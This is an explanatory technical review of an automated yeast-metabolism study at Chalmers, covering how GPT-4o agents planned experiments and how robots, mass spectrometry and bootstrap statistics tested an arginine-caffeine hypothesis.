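A hypothesis such as "less arginine, more resistance to caffeine" doesn't specify experimental details such as how much caffeine or arginine to add, or which cultures to compare. In the Chalmers system, a language model chooses these details. It planned eight experiments, seven for mined hypotheses and one for the follow-up hypothesis about aminoadipate.

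### One model in three roles

Brunnsåker and colleagues divided the planning among three agents. All three used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although the researchers often write "LLMs" in the plural. A program sent text to OpenAI's servers and received text back. The model could use earlier requests only if the program included them in the new one, so the agents differed only in the instructions and context they received.

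The first agent explains the hypothesis and drafts a plan. It always receives the same context, which covers scientific background, the laboratory's protocols and the limits of its equipment. The program has the agent write several versions, which differ because a language model generates text piece by piece and normally chooses each piece partly at random.

The second agent picks the best version based on safety, fidelity to the context and relevance to yeast physiology. Brunnsåker's thesis gives "select the hypothesis likely to be the most informative" as an example of prompt wording, but the article's three criteria don't include informativeness. A person then checks the chosen plan for safety.

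The third agent converts the plan into JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields that programs can read. Software checks the file against the original context and hypothesis. If the file fails any check, the agent generates it again, up to three times.

A diagram in the thesis shows only the planner and the converter. The selecting agent may be a later addition, or Brunnsåker may have left it out to keep the diagram simple.

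Choosing among several drafts helps if mistakes are occasional. If each draft had an independent 20% chance of a serious mistake, all three drafts would contain one only 0.8% of the time. But drafts from the same model with the same context are not independent. An error in GPT-4o's reading of a hypothesis may appear in every draft, and GPT-4o may then fail to detect it when judging them. A different model or a program with fixed rules would provide a more independent check.

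### The plan for arginine and caffeine

The prompt templates are in GenExp, the project's GitHub repository, and the graph database stores the prompts and responses for each hypothesis. In the caffeine experiment, the hypothesis was the mined caffeine rule with "− Arginine" in front, where the minus sign stands for the negative coefficient.

The prompt also affects what counts as a test. Given their prompt, Brunnsåker and colleagues interpret "A implies B" as a statement about interventions. Bringing about A should lead to B, and leaving out the intervention should not. An optional negative control, which is a different intervention, should not lead to B either. In this experiment, A is a higher arginine level and B is lower resistance to caffeine, so the plan needs cultures with added arginine, cultures without it, and cultures with alanine instead as the negative control.

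The plan must also include each of these without caffeine, because arginine might slow growth by itself. A figure in Brunnsåker's thesis shows the eight resulting conditions. Four contain caffeine at a concentration of 5 millimolar (mM), and four contain none. In each group, one condition has no added amino acid, and the other three have 0.1 mM arginine, 5 mM arginine or 5 mM alanine.

The figure also describes each condition in words, in a style that changes from plate to plate. One caffeine condition is "High arginine supplementation with caffeine treatment", while a spermine condition is "Growth with high glutamate supplementation and spermine treatment". The variation suggests these descriptions came from the language model's plans.

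The caffeine rule contains no dose, so the planner had to find one within the laboratory's limits. The lithium rule does include a dose, 0.1 M, and the experiment used the same amount. The thesis figure gives the doses for three experiments:

| Experiment | Stressor | Supplement, low and high dose | Negative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine and caffeine | 5 mM | 0.1 mM and 5 mM | 5 mM alanine |
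| Glutamate and spermine | 1 mM | 5 mM and 10 mM | 10 mM alanine |
| Glutamate and formic acid | 10 mM | 1 mM and 10 mM | 10 mM alanine or arginine |

In each case the control has the same concentration as the high dose of the supplement, which makes the two easy to compare. The low doses are a fiftieth, a half and a tenth of the high dose, with no obvious pattern, and they differ between the two glutamate experiments. The low dose of arginine in the caffeine experiment, 0.1 mM, is so close to zero that the experiment gives little information about intermediate doses. The main text of the article doesn't explain these choices.

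It is unclear whether the control in the formic acid experiment was alanine or arginine. Brunnsåker and colleagues name alanine in the article, but most of the labels in the thesis figure read "arginine". The JSON file for that plate should show which one the plan specified.

A file for the caffeine experiment might look like this. The doses are the real ones, but the layout and field names are invented.

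```
{
  "stressor": {"name": "caffeine", "dose_mM": 5},
  "supplement": {"name": "arginine", "doses_mM": [0.1, 5]},
  "negative_control": {"name": "alanine", "dose_mM": 5},
  "predicted_effect": "decreased resistance"
}
```

Simple checks could confirm that the file names the right compounds, that the laboratory has them in stock and that the doses are within its limits. Checking the direction of the predicted effect is harder here. The mined hypothesis links less arginine to increased resistance, but a correct plan adds arginine and predicts decreased resistance, so a program that only looked for matching words would reject the correct file.

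Repeated attempts make it more likely that a file will pass the checks, but they can't remove errors that the checks miss. Suppose that 70% of generated files are correct, 20% contain an error that the checks catch and 10% contain one that they miss. If the attempts are independent, a first attempt and three retries will all fail only 0.16% of the time. But 12.5% of the files that pass (10 out of every 80) will contain an error, and more retries would not lower that share. Brunnsåker and colleagues don't report in the main text how many files failed or what was wrong with them.

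### From the file to the machines

The remaining steps use conventional software. A program reads the experimental variables from the JSON file and passes them to PLAID, a tool for designing plate layouts. PLAID uses constraint programming, in which the user states conditions and a solver searches for a solution that satisfies them all.

The layout matters because a well's position can affect growth. For example, wells at the edge of a plate tend to lose more water, and a standard 96-well plate has 36 of them. If most of the caffeine cultures were there, the effect of evaporation could be mistaken for an effect of caffeine. Spreading each condition's cultures across the plate reduces this risk. Purely random placement would do so on average, but it can still put several similar cultures together by chance. Brunnsåker notes in the thesis that such precautions matter especially when a system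 uses its own results to choose further experiments, since it could otherwise pursue a statistically fragile result.

Another program combines the layout with the list of stock solutions to produce a dispensing scheme. For each transfer, the scheme tells the pipetting robot where to draw liquid, where to release it and how much to move. The volume follows from

volume to add = target concentration × final volume in the well / stock concentration.

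If the final volume were 200 microlitres and the arginine stock were 100 mM, a 5 mM dose would take 10 microlitres of stock. A 0.1 mM dose would take only 0.2 microlitres, which many pipetting robots can't dispense accurately, so the laboratory would need a weaker stock. The prompt includes the laboratory's limits partly because a chemically sensible plan can be impossible to carry out with the solutions available.

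The software also writes the run-list, the order in which samples enter the mass spectrometer. It randomises the order because the instrument's sensitivity can drift during a run. If all the untreated samples went first and all the caffeine samples last, the drift would look like a difference between the two groups. The list also includes quality-control samples at regular points, which are portions of a reference extract. Their contents should be the same each time, so later programs can use them to correct for drift. Injections of pure solvent between blocks of samples show whether material from one sample has carried over into the next.

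These quality-control samples take up a large part of the instrument's time, accounting for 336 of the study's 976 injections. The other 640 come to 80 for each of the eight plates, which is consistent with ten cultures per condition and eight conditions.

The statistical analysis also takes its concentrations from the JSON file. If the third agent wrote 0.5 mM where the plan had 5 mM, both the robot and the analysis would use 0.5 mM. The result would be valid for that concentration, but nothing in the data would reveal that it differed from the plan.

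### Confused directions and unused mechanisms

Each hypothesis in the study concerns one stressor and one amino acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that, in testing, the language model "struggled somewhat" with hypotheses that combined several conditions. It confused the direction of effects and misinterpreted what it means for several conditions to hold at once. The researchers don't say how often it made these errors.

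Such combinations are difficult. Take the invented hypothesis that strains with increased resistance to caffeine and decreased resistance to lithium contain less arginine. The planner must apply this only to strains with both traits. It must also reverse the statement, because the robot can only add arginine, and predict that arginine lowers resistance to caffeine but raises resistance to lithium. If the model got each of the three directions in the original statement right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right only 86% of the time.

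Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest trying newer models or making the agents work directly with the graph database, which would restrict what they can infer. In his thesis, Brunnsåker adds that language models may invent entities, misread their context or propose experiments that are well formed but scientifically infeasible. He concludes that the models' output needs careful validation, and often human oversight, before anyone acts on it.

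The simple hypotheses hardly needed a language model, because the rule and the regression had already determined most of the experiment. The same eight conditions fit all three experiments in the thesis figure. A fixed template could have filled in nearly everything except the missing doses, which could have come from a table of commonly used concentrations. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based programs could have replaced the language model in some steps, but they argue that such programs take time and expertise to write and test, whereas GPT-4o let them build a prototype quickly and connect abstract rules with practical laboratory work.

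Flexibility is a good reason to use a language model in a prototype, since a template would be of little use for a different kind of experiment. But the researchers would still have to write new files for converting data into the graph database, and new queries for searching it, before the system could handle other forms of hypothesis or other protocols.

GPT-4o also suggested biological mechanisms for the hypotheses, probably drawing on biology it had learned in training. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that they made too little use of these suggestions. A mechanism could have led to a more informative experiment. For example, if the planner had proposed that caffeine and arginine interact through TORC1, the next test could have replaced caffeine with rapamycin, which inhibits TORC1 more specifically. A similar interaction between rapamycin and arginine would have supported the explanation.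 A template could not have suggested a mechanism, so this is arguably where a language model had the most to add.

### The claim about logical scaffolding

Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that a logical scaffold of mined rules, controlled vocabularies and experimental constraints makes the language model more dependable. The wording of the claim has changed over time. The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* lists the benefits as fewer hallucinations and more reliable output. Their later abstract replaces hallucinations with "output incoherence", and the journal version refers to better coherence and reliability. The introduction to the journal article also lists better traceability and fewer speculative outputs.

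Mined rules and stored prompts make the process traceable. Showing that the scaffold also improves coherence and reliability would require counting errors with and without it, and the main text reports no such comparison. In the thesis, Brunnsåker writes that the approach has many advantages over earlier methods such as Google's AI co-scientist, in which language models generate the hypotheses, but he gives no error rates for either system.

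There are too few experiments to settle the matter. Even if all eight plans had been sound at the first attempt, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. The trouble with combined hypotheses also calls for caution, because it arose in a system that already used logical rules. The plans may have worked mainly because the hypotheses were simple.

A fair test would give the same version of GPT-4o the same hypotheses with different parts of the scaffold removed. One version of the prompt might state the hypothesis in ordinary English instead of as a rule, another might leave out the laboratory's limits, and a third might do both. Reviewers who didn't know which version had produced a plan could then record whether it

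- predicted the right direction,
- used a suitable control,
- named only real compounds that the laboratory had in stock,
- and gave doses that the robot could dispense.

They could also compare repeated plans for the same hypothesis to see how consistent they were.

This test would need few resources, since the plans could be judged without running the robots and the system already has 1,933 hypotheses to draw on. Detecting a fall in the share of sound plans from 90% to 70% would take about 60 plans per version, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing whether mined rules lead to better hypotheses than a language model's own ideas would need more resources, because it would require laboratory experiments.

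Other researchers have run tests with similar designs. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, repeated two batches 20 times each to measure random variation. They also ran the model with and without the resource files that normally came with its prompt, which is close to the comparison missing at Chalmers. Corpas, Iacoangeli and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGenomics*, used three experimental arms to compare nine language models on 110 cases about how genes affect the response to drugs.

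Researchers can also measure confusion about direction. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* tested whether three recent models could give the interactions in cell-signalling networks, including which molecule acts on which. It prompted each model ten times per network to measure reproducibility, and compared the answers with networks that experts had compiled from the literature. The Chalmers team could check its plans against the mined rules in much the same way.

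Newer models may need less help with basic design. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 planned experiments for the laboratory company Ginkgo Bioworks on making proteins outside living cells. Only two of the 480 plates (about 0.4%) had fundamental design flaws, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. The task was different, so this isn't an error rate for the Chalmers planner. But it is a reason to include a current model as well as GPT-4o in a comparison, because a scaffold that helped the older model might make little difference to a newer one.

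## Growing the yeast and measuring its metabolites

A liquid handler, a robot that pipettes measured volumes of liquid, follows the dispensing scheme to prepare a separate plate for each hypothesis. For the caffeine experiment, it combines growth medium with stock solutions of caffeine, arginine and alanine to fill the eight groups of wells in the plan, four with caffeine and four without. A person makes the stock solutions beforehand by dissolving each compound in sterile water.

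### The medium and the strain

The yeast grows in a sparse medium containing vitamins, minerals, ammonium sulphate for nitrogen, and 2% glucose for carbon and energy. The medium also contains ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills many bacteria but doesn't harm yeast. Bacteria would also turn a well cloudy, and a cloudiness reading can't distinguish their growth from that of yeast.

The reference strain, Δho, lacks *HO*, a gene that yeast uses to switch mating type and doesn't need in these experiments. Δho can make all its own amino acids, which is less common in laboratory yeast. Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, grew the widely used strain BY4741 in Eve and added methionine, leucine, histidine and uracil to the medium because BY4741 cannot make them. Three of these are amino acids, so adding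 them would have complicated a study of what amino acids do.

### Twenty hours in Eve

A program writes a script for Overlord, the software that controls Eve's robots and instruments. The script specifies the plate reader's settings and the growing time, which was 20 hours for every plate.

Bjurström and colleagues describe Eve's routine in their own study, which used the same make of plate reader. The cultures grew at 30 °C. Every 20 minutes, Eve took the plate out of the incubator, shook it, lifted the lid to let in air and measured the cloudiness of each well. Shaking disperses yeast cells that have sunk to the bottom of a well, where they would distort the reading. On the same schedule, a 20-hour experiment would give about 60 readings per culture.

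The reader shines light with a wavelength of 600 nanometres through each well and calculates the optical density (OD),

OD = log₁₀(*I*₀ / *I*)

where *I*₀ is the intensity of the light going in and *I* is the intensity of the light that reaches the detector. An OD of 0.3 means that about half the light gets through, and an OD of 1 means that a tenth does. Yeast cells mostly scatter the light instead of absorbing it. In a dense culture, some of the scattered light bounces off a second cell and reaches the detector after all, so the OD rises more slowly than the number of cells. Dead cells scatter light as well, so the OD can stay high after a stressor has killed part of a culture.

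### Stopping metabolism and opening the cells

Many metabolites turn over within seconds, so their levels can change while a robot is handling the plate. Brunnsåker notes that even taking cells out of an incubator alters their temperature and oxygen supply, which may set off a stress response. The measured levels can then reflect the effects of sampling as well as those of the experiment.

To limit such changes, a robot transfers the cultures into an equal volume of methanol at −80 °C. In this step, called quenching, the cold nearly stops the cells' enzymes. A centrifuge then spins the plate for ten minutes at 2,240 times the force of gravity, packing the cells into a pellet at the bottom of each well, and the liquid above them is discarded.

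Next, a liquid handler adds 150 microlitres of boiling 80% ethanol to each pellet and shakes the plate for two minutes on a block at 100 °C. The hot ethanol breaks open the cells, destroys their enzymes and dissolves the small molecules. Finally, air pressure pushes the extract through a filter with pores of 0.2 micrometres, which holds back the debris.

This automates a protocol from the group's 2023 paper, *High-throughput metabolomics for the design and validation of a diauxic shift model*, whose introduction describes sample processing as a long-standing bottleneck in measuring the contents of cells. In 2024, the group was still quenching and extracting yeast by hand in its work on the mass spectrometer.

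Medium left on the pellet may have contaminated the measurements. The methods section of the 2026 article mentions no washing step, and the discarded liquid contains whatever the robot added to the culture. In the high-arginine wells, the methanol dilutes any arginine still in the medium from 5 mM to at most 2.5 mM, so each microlitre left behind could add up to 2.5 nanomoles to the arginine attributed to the cells. The glutamate results suggest that the problem was not severe, because measured glutamate did not clearly rise even in cultures that received 10 mM of it. But yeast naturally contains a lot of glutamate, which could hide a small amount of contamination. The same amount would distort the arginine measurements more.

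### Identifying molecules by mass and shape

A sampling machine called the RapidFire sucks up a little of each extract and passes it through a small cartridge. The cartridge briefly holds polar molecules, such as amino acids, while some of the salt and other unwanted material washes away. The molecules then enter the mass spectrometer, an Agilent 6560, which gives them an electric charge and separates the ions in two ways.

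The mass-to-charge ratio (*m/z*) is the mass of an ion divided by its number of charges. Arginine has a mass of 174.11 daltons (a hydrogen atom has a mass of about 1). It usually picks up one proton, which gives an *m/z* of 175.12. With a second proton, it would have two charges and an *m/z* of 88.06. The instrument measures *m/z* by accelerating the ions along a flight path and timing them, since ions with a lower *m/z* fly faster.

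Before this flight, the ions drift through a tube of gas under a weak electric field. This step is called ion mobility separation. Compact ions slip through the gas quickly, while more extended ions of the same mass hit more gas molecules and arrive later, much as a flat sheet of paper falls more slowly than a crumpled one. The collision cross-section (CCS) is the effective area that an ion presents to the gas, in square ångströms. A common formula relates it to the arrival time *t*:

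*t* = *t*₀ + *b* · (*Ω* / *z*) · √(*m* / (*m* + *M*))

Here *Ω* is the CCS, *z* the number of charges on the ion, *m* its mass and *M* the mass of a gas molecule. The constants *t*₀ and *b* depend on the instrument. Software calculates them from the arrival times of a few ions with known CCS values, and can then convert the arrival time of any other ion into a CCS.

The instrument can separate some similar molecules by mass alone. Glutamine and lysine both weigh about 146 daltons, but their ions have *m/z* values of 147.08 and 147.11, which the instrument can resolve. Isomers, such as leucine and isoleucine, consist of the same atoms in different arrangements. They have exactly the same mass, so this instrument can separate them only by shape. Some isomers, including these two, have such similar shapes that they are hard to tell apart in a drift tube. The CCS also helps to rule out unrelated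 molecules that have nearly the right mass, though it adds less information than a completely independent property would, because heavier ions tend to be larger.

Brunnsåker and colleagues compiled a library of expected values for metabolites in the Yeast9 model, taking CCS values from the AllCCS database. Where nobody had measured the CCS of a common amino acid ion, they used a predicted value. If a prediction is too far off, the software may miss a real peak or assign a neighbouring one to the wrong molecule.

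### What AutonoMS automates

Mass spectrometers normally need a trained operator to load methods, start runs and process files. *AutonoMS* (Reder, Bjurström and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that took over most of this work at Chalmers. The software starts from a table of samples and settings, which a person or another program can write. In the new system, the table comes from the experimental plan.

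AutonoMS then works through these steps:

- It converts the table into instrument files and starts each run.
- It divides the raw recording, a single file for many injections, into one file per well.
- It untangles the ion mobility signal. To detect more ions, the instrument releases them in overlapping pulses, which the software has to separate afterwards.
- It calibrates the CCS using the most recent injection of known ions.
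- It passes the data to Skyline, a free program that finds the peaks and measures their areas, and produces a table of metabolites.

The manufacturer's software has no complete programming interface, so AutonoMS operates its windows and menus as a person would with a mouse. It does this on two computers, one for the RapidFire and one for the mass spectrometer. This works with the existing equipment, but a software update that moves a button could break it.

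Reder and colleagues compared AutonoMS with the manufacturer's workflow on a set of known chemicals. AutonoMS finished in 25 minutes instead of an hour, but the comparison covered one small task. The bigger benefit is probably that nobody had to sit with the instrument, though people still carried plates to it and cleaned it.

### Quality control

The Chalmers pipeline has no operator to notice that a peak looks odd, so it combines several checks to catch faults that a person might spot.

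| Check | Fault | How the fault would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reference samples | The instrument's sensitivity drifts | Portions of the same extract give steadily larger or smaller peaks |
| Solvent blanks | Residue from an earlier sample, or impurities | Peaks appear in an injection that contains no yeast extract |
| Random order | Drift coincides with a treatment | A whole group looks high or low because of when it was injected |
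| Sip sensor | The RapidFire draws too little sample | The sip takes 600 milliseconds or longer |
| Normalisation | Samples contain different amounts of cell material | Nearly all peaks in a sample differ from the reference by the same factor |
| Imputation | The software finds no peak for a metabolite in some samples | The table has gaps |
| Outlier removal | An extraction or injection fails | One sample's overall profile is far from the others |

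At Chalmers, a person made the reference samples by growing the reference strain overnight in plain medium, extracting it by hand and freezing the extract in advance. Many laboratories instead pool a little of every extract in the study. The Chalmers method gives a stable reference that can serve for many plates, but the extract contains none of the stressors or supplements, so it can't be used to detect drift in the signal of a compound that occurs only in treated cultures.

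One metabolite can appear at several *m/z* values, for instance with a proton or a sodium ion attached. The software uses the form whose peak varies least across the reference samples.

The software also drops a metabolite entirely if its average peak is smaller than in the blanks, or if it is missing from more than a third of the study samples (27 or more on a plate with 80 cultures). The second condition removes unreliable signals, but it could also discard a metabolite that builds up in only one of the eight groups, which might be the most interesting one on the plate.

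Normalisation is necessary because a culture stunted by caffeine yields fewer cells and so less of every metabolite. The software uses probabilistic quotient normalisation, which divides each peak in a sample by the same peak in the reference, takes the median of these ratios, and divides every peak in the sample by that median. If five metabolites have ratios of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0, the median is 2.0, so the software halves every peak, and the fifth metabolite ends up at three times the reference level instead of six. The method assumes that most metabolites don't change relative to one another. If a stressor halved most of the metabolites in each cell, the software would double every peak, as if the sample were smaller, and the unchanged metabolites would seem to have risen.

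The software then estimates each remaining missing value from the sample's other metabolites, using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This works well if values are missing by accident, but often a value is missing because the level was too low to detect. The model is trained only on samples where the metabolite was detected, so its estimates will tend to be too high and make a real fall look smaller than it was.

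The test for outliers first compresses each sample's metabolite levels into a few combined scores, known as principal components. It then calculates

*T*² = Σₐ *t*ₐ² / *s*ₐ²

where *t*ₐ is the sample's score on component *a* and *s*ₐ² is the variance of that score across all samples. A large *T*² means that the sample is far from the centre of the data. The software uses a 95% limit for *T*², and a 99% limit for the part of the profile that the components leave unexplained. If exceeding the first limit is enough for exclusion, the test will remove about 5% of samples even when nothing has gone wrong, or 32 of the 640 in this study. Samples with a strong biological response are also more likely to go.

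### How many cultures the study measured

The 976 injections included 336 reference samples, or 42 per plate. The other 640 are consistent with each of the eight plates holding ten cultures from each of eight groups. Brunnsåker and colleagues count 52 conditions among the cultures, made up of 21 nutrient compositions and eight treatments.

Eight plates with eight groups each make 64 groups, but there are only 52 conditions because some occur on several plates. The eight treatments are the seven stressors and the absence of a stressor. Four groups on each plate had no stressor, and these 32 groups cover 21 conditions, one for each nutrient composition. The other 32 groups had a stressor and cover 31 conditions, because two plates used formic acid and both include a group with formic acid alone.

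The article gives "up to 10" replicates per condition in one place and "a minimum of 10" in another. The first figure is for a single plate and the second is for the whole study, so they don't conflict. A condition that occurs on only one plate has ten cultures. Yeast with neither stressor nor supplement occurs on all eight plates, so it should have 80. These figures count the cultures measured, and some conditions may have had fewer than ten left after the quality checks.

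Ten replicates is a good number for this kind of experiment, but for most conditions with a stressor, all ten grew on the same plate in the same run. The replicates show how much cultures vary from well to well, but not whether the result would be the same a month later. They also wouldn't reveal a badly prepared caffeine stock, because it would affect every caffeine culture equally.

The study measured each culture's metabolites separately, so the Chalmers AI scientist has both a set of metabolite levels and a growth curve for each culture. It relies on this pairing when it searches for metabolites that predict growth. Small volumes can make separate measurement difficult. Bjurström and colleagues grew yeast in 80-microlitre wells and had to pool 96 of them to get enough material for one replicate.

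### Speed, coverage and flux

Liquid chromatography is the usual way to separate metabolites before they enter a mass spectrometer. The metabolites travel through a long column at different speeds. The chromatography method Bjurström and colleagues used took at least 10.5 minutes per sample, so 976 injections would take a little over seven days. Reder and colleagues ran 368 injections of yeast extract in 38 minutes by sending the samples straight into the mass spectrometer. The cartridge in the newer study adds some time to each injection, but the method is still rapid.

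Rapid injection separates the molecules less well than chromatography, delivering them almost together rather than over several minutes. They then compete for charge, and an abundant compound can weaken the signal of a scarce one, an effect called ion suppression. Ion mobility doesn't prevent this because it separates the molecules only after they have been charged. Brunnsåker considers rapid separation combined with ion mobility an effective compromise between speed and resolution. That seems reasonable for amino acids, which are small, fairly abundant and the main targets of the hypotheses.

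Coverage of the rest of metabolism is thin. Reder and colleagues found 812 distinct signals in yeast extract, but their panel of identified metabolites with strong signals and published CCS values had only 35 members. Peaks below a certain size varied so much between injections that they were of little use. Slower methods also have gaps. Bjurström and colleagues had predictions for 85 metabolites, identified 14 of them with chromatography, and kept nine after quality control. If an unmeasured metabolite protects yeast from a stressor, the system can at best pick out a measured one whose level rises and falls with that of the unmeasured one.

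The peak areas are also relative. They can show that one culture contains twice as much arginine as another, but converting them to concentrations would require calibration with known amounts. They also can't be used to compare the amounts of arginine and lysine, because some molecules take up charge more easily than others.

The glutamate result is hard to interpret because a level measured at the end of the experiment gives little information about flux. The cells may not have taken up the added glutamate, or they may have converted it into something else as fast as they took it up. Feeding the cells glutamate labelled with a heavy carbon isotope would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the mass spectrometer could then detect the labelled atoms in other molecules.

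Sampling every culture after 20 hours also risks comparing cultures at different stages of growth. Yeast first ferments glucose to ethanol, then consumes the ethanol when the glucose runs out. Brunnsåker describes this switch, the diauxic shift, as a major metabolic change that is clearly visible in metabolite data. By the 20th hour, an untreated culture may have passed it while a culture slowed by caffeine is still using glucose. Some of the differences between them would then reflect their stage of growth rather than a direct effect of caffeine on metabolism. The check on whether a supplement accumulates is less affected because it compares only cultures without the stressor, which grow at more similar rates.

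## Testing a prediction against the data

Statistical software uses the growth curves to estimate how much the supplement changes resistance to the stressor. It also uses the metabolite levels to check whether the supplement built up inside the cells.

### From a growth curve to one number

The software first looks for wells with abnormal readings, for example because a bubble blocked the light. For each curve, it checks the logarithm of the AUC, the final OD and the total variation. Total variation is the sum of all the rises and falls between readings, so it is high for a jagged curve. Brunnsåker and colleagues exclude a well, and report it, if any of these features is more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median.

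The MAD is the median distance from the median. If five cultures had AUCs of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 160, the median would be 100 and the MAD would be 5, so the last culture would be 12 MADs from the median. It would be only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its extreme value inflates both the mean and the standard deviation.

The main text doesn't say whether the software rescales the MAD, which affects how strict the rule is. In normally distributed data, three plain MADs equal about two standard deviations, so the rule would remove about 4% of sound wells for each feature. Many programs multiply the MAD by 1.48 to match a standard deviation, which would reduce the loss to about 0.3%. The software presumably compares each culture only with others that had the same treatment. Otherwise, the cultures that responded most strongly to caffeine could be removed as outliers.

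The medium and the plastic also block a little light. To correct for this, the software subtracts the average reading of the three nearest blanks, which are wells without yeast. It then smooths each curve by fitting simple lines or curves to short stretches of it, and calculates the area underneath with the trapezoidal rule:

AUC = Σₖ (*t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*ₖ) · (ODₖ + ODₖ₊₁) / 2

Here *t*ₖ is the time of reading *k*, and ODₖ is the smoothed OD at that time. Two readings of 0.10 and 0.14, taken 20 minutes apart, add 0.12 × ⅓ hour, or 0.04, to the area.

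### The growth model

The software fits one model to all the cultures on a plate. The methods section of the article describes its terms in words, and a figure in Brunnsåker's thesis shows the terms as the software labels them. For the caffeine experiment, the model is

ln(AUC) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃(*S* × *D*) + *β*₄*N* + *β*₅(*S* × *N*) + *ε*

where *S* is 1 if the culture contains caffeine and 0 if it doesn't, *D* is the dose of arginine in mM, and *N* is 1 for cultures with the alanine control and 0 for the rest. The last term, *ε*, is the variation that the model leaves unexplained.

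The coefficient *β*₁ gives the effect of caffeine alone, and *β*₂ the effect of each millimolar of arginine alone. The hypothesis depends mainly on *β*₃, the interaction between caffeine and arginine. If *β*₃ is zero, arginine changes growth by the same percentage with or without caffeine. A negative *β*₃ means arginine reduces growth more, or increases it less, when caffeine is present. The control has its own interaction, *β*₅.

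Because the model uses the logarithm of the AUC, effects that add up in the equation multiply in terms of growth. A coefficient *β* changes the AUC by

100 × (exp(*β*) − 1) percent.

A coefficient of −0.69 halves the AUC. If a stressor and a supplement each halve it and don't interact, together they reduce it to a quarter. Pharmacologists often use the same rule, called Bliss independence, to judge combinations of drugs.

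A model of the AUC itself would subtract the losses instead of multiplying the effects, and would predict no growth in that example. If the real culture grew to 20% of the untreated level, the compounds would appear to make each other more harmful under the logarithmic model and less harmful under the other. The choice of scale can therefore change the size and even the direction of an interaction.

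### The arginine and caffeine result

Brunnsåker and colleagues report three main effects for this experiment:

- 5 mM caffeine reduced the AUC by 53.4% (p < 0.001).
- Arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% per mM (p < 0.05).
- The interaction reduced it by a further 19.0% per mM (p < 0.001).

The table below converts these effects into growth as a percentage of the untreated level. All its figures are calculated from the published effects and are not measured averages.

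| Caffeine | Arginine | Growth with no interaction | Growth with the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% |
| None | 0.1 mM | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| None | 5 mM | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 mM | None | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| 5 mM | 0.1 mM | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| 5 mM | 5 mM | 41.1% | 14.3% |

The last row comes from multiplying the effects. Caffeine leaves 0.466 of the growth, and 5 mM arginine leaves 0.975⁵, or 0.881, of that. Without an interaction, the result would be 0.411. The interaction multiplies it by 0.81⁵, or 0.349, which gives 0.143. At 5 mM, the interaction alone therefore reduces growth by about 65%.

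The choice of scale doesn't change the direction here. Subtracting the separate losses from 100% would predict growth of about 35%, which is still far above 14%.

The figure of 19.0% per mM is less informative than it looks. It comes from a model in which each extra millimolar of arginine has the same proportional effect, but the experiment had no doses between 0.1 and 5 mM. The estimate therefore mostly spreads the effect of the 5 mM dose evenly over five 1 mM steps.

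Logarithms also magnify small errors in cultures that hardly grow. Suppose the blank readings are slightly too high, so the software subtracts an extra 2% of the untreated AUC from every culture. The AUC would fall by 2% in the untreated cultures but by about 14% in those with both caffeine and 5 mM arginine. The calculated interaction would change from −65% to −69%, so this error could not explain the result. It could matter more in an experiment with a stronger stressor or a weaker interaction.

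### Resampling the cultures

The p-values come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. If a plate has 80 cultures, the program draws 80 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cultures appear more than once, and on average about 37% don't appear at all. The program refits the model to this new set and records the coefficients. It repeats the process 5,000 times.

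If a coefficient hardly changes, the result doesn't depend on a few unusual wells. The middle 95% of the 5,000 values form the confidence interval. A common way to get a p-value is to double the share of values on the less common side of zero. For example, if 20 of the 5,000 interaction coefficients were positive and the rest negative, the p-value would be 0.008. The main text doesn't give the exact formula.

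Brunnsåker and colleagues chose the bootstrap because AUCs can be skewed and can vary more in some groups than in others. Either would violate the assumptions behind the standard formulas for p-values in a linear model. But the bootstrap resamples only the cultures that grew, and with only ten per group, the intervals will tend to be slightly too narrow.

### How specific the effect is to arginine

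The alanine control also made caffeine more harmful. Its interaction was −31.6% at 5 mM (p < 0.01), compared with about −65% for arginine at the same dose. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that alanine's smaller effect confirms that the intervention was specific.

This conclusion applies their definition of a hypothesis loosely. Under that definition, a negative control should not produce the predicted outcome, but alanine did, though more weakly than arginine. The data fit the claim that arginine has the larger effect better than the claim that only arginine has it.

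Testing the first claim requires comparing the two interactions directly. In caffeine, growth with arginine is 0.349 of the level expected from the separate effects, and growth with alanine is 0.684 of the level expected. The ratio of these two values is 0.51, so arginine reduces growth by about 49% beyond the interaction it shares with alanine. The main text gives no confidence interval for this difference, but the software could easily calculate one by comparing the two interactions in each of the 5,000 resamples.

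Even at equal concentrations, arginine supplies more nitrogen than alanine, with four nitrogen atoms per molecule instead of one. The ammonium sulphate in the medium already supplies nitrogen, so the difference may not matter much, but the comparison with alanine can't rule out an effect. Arginine is also alkaline and may have changed the acidity of the medium, unless someone neutralised the stock solution.

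Amino acids can themselves have large effects on yeast. *Sugar-induced cell death (SICD) in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes a form of death that occurs when yeast has sugar but lacks other nutrients. In its experiments, 5 mM arginine was very effective at rescuing cells from 110 mM glucose. The Chalmers medium has about the same glucose concentration, but 5 mM arginine slightly slowed growth in it. The same dose can evidently help or harm yeast depending on what else is present, so a compound that seems harmless in plain medium may not be a neutral control under stress.

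### The two links in a hypothesis

Each hypothesis has two links, from supplement to accumulation and from accumulation to resistance. The growth model does not test the first link, because it uses only the amount of arginine that the robot added.

For the first link, the software uses a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the metabolite's level between groups of cultures without the stressor. The test ranks the cultures from two groups by arginine level and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Because the test uses only this order, one extreme measurement has little influence.

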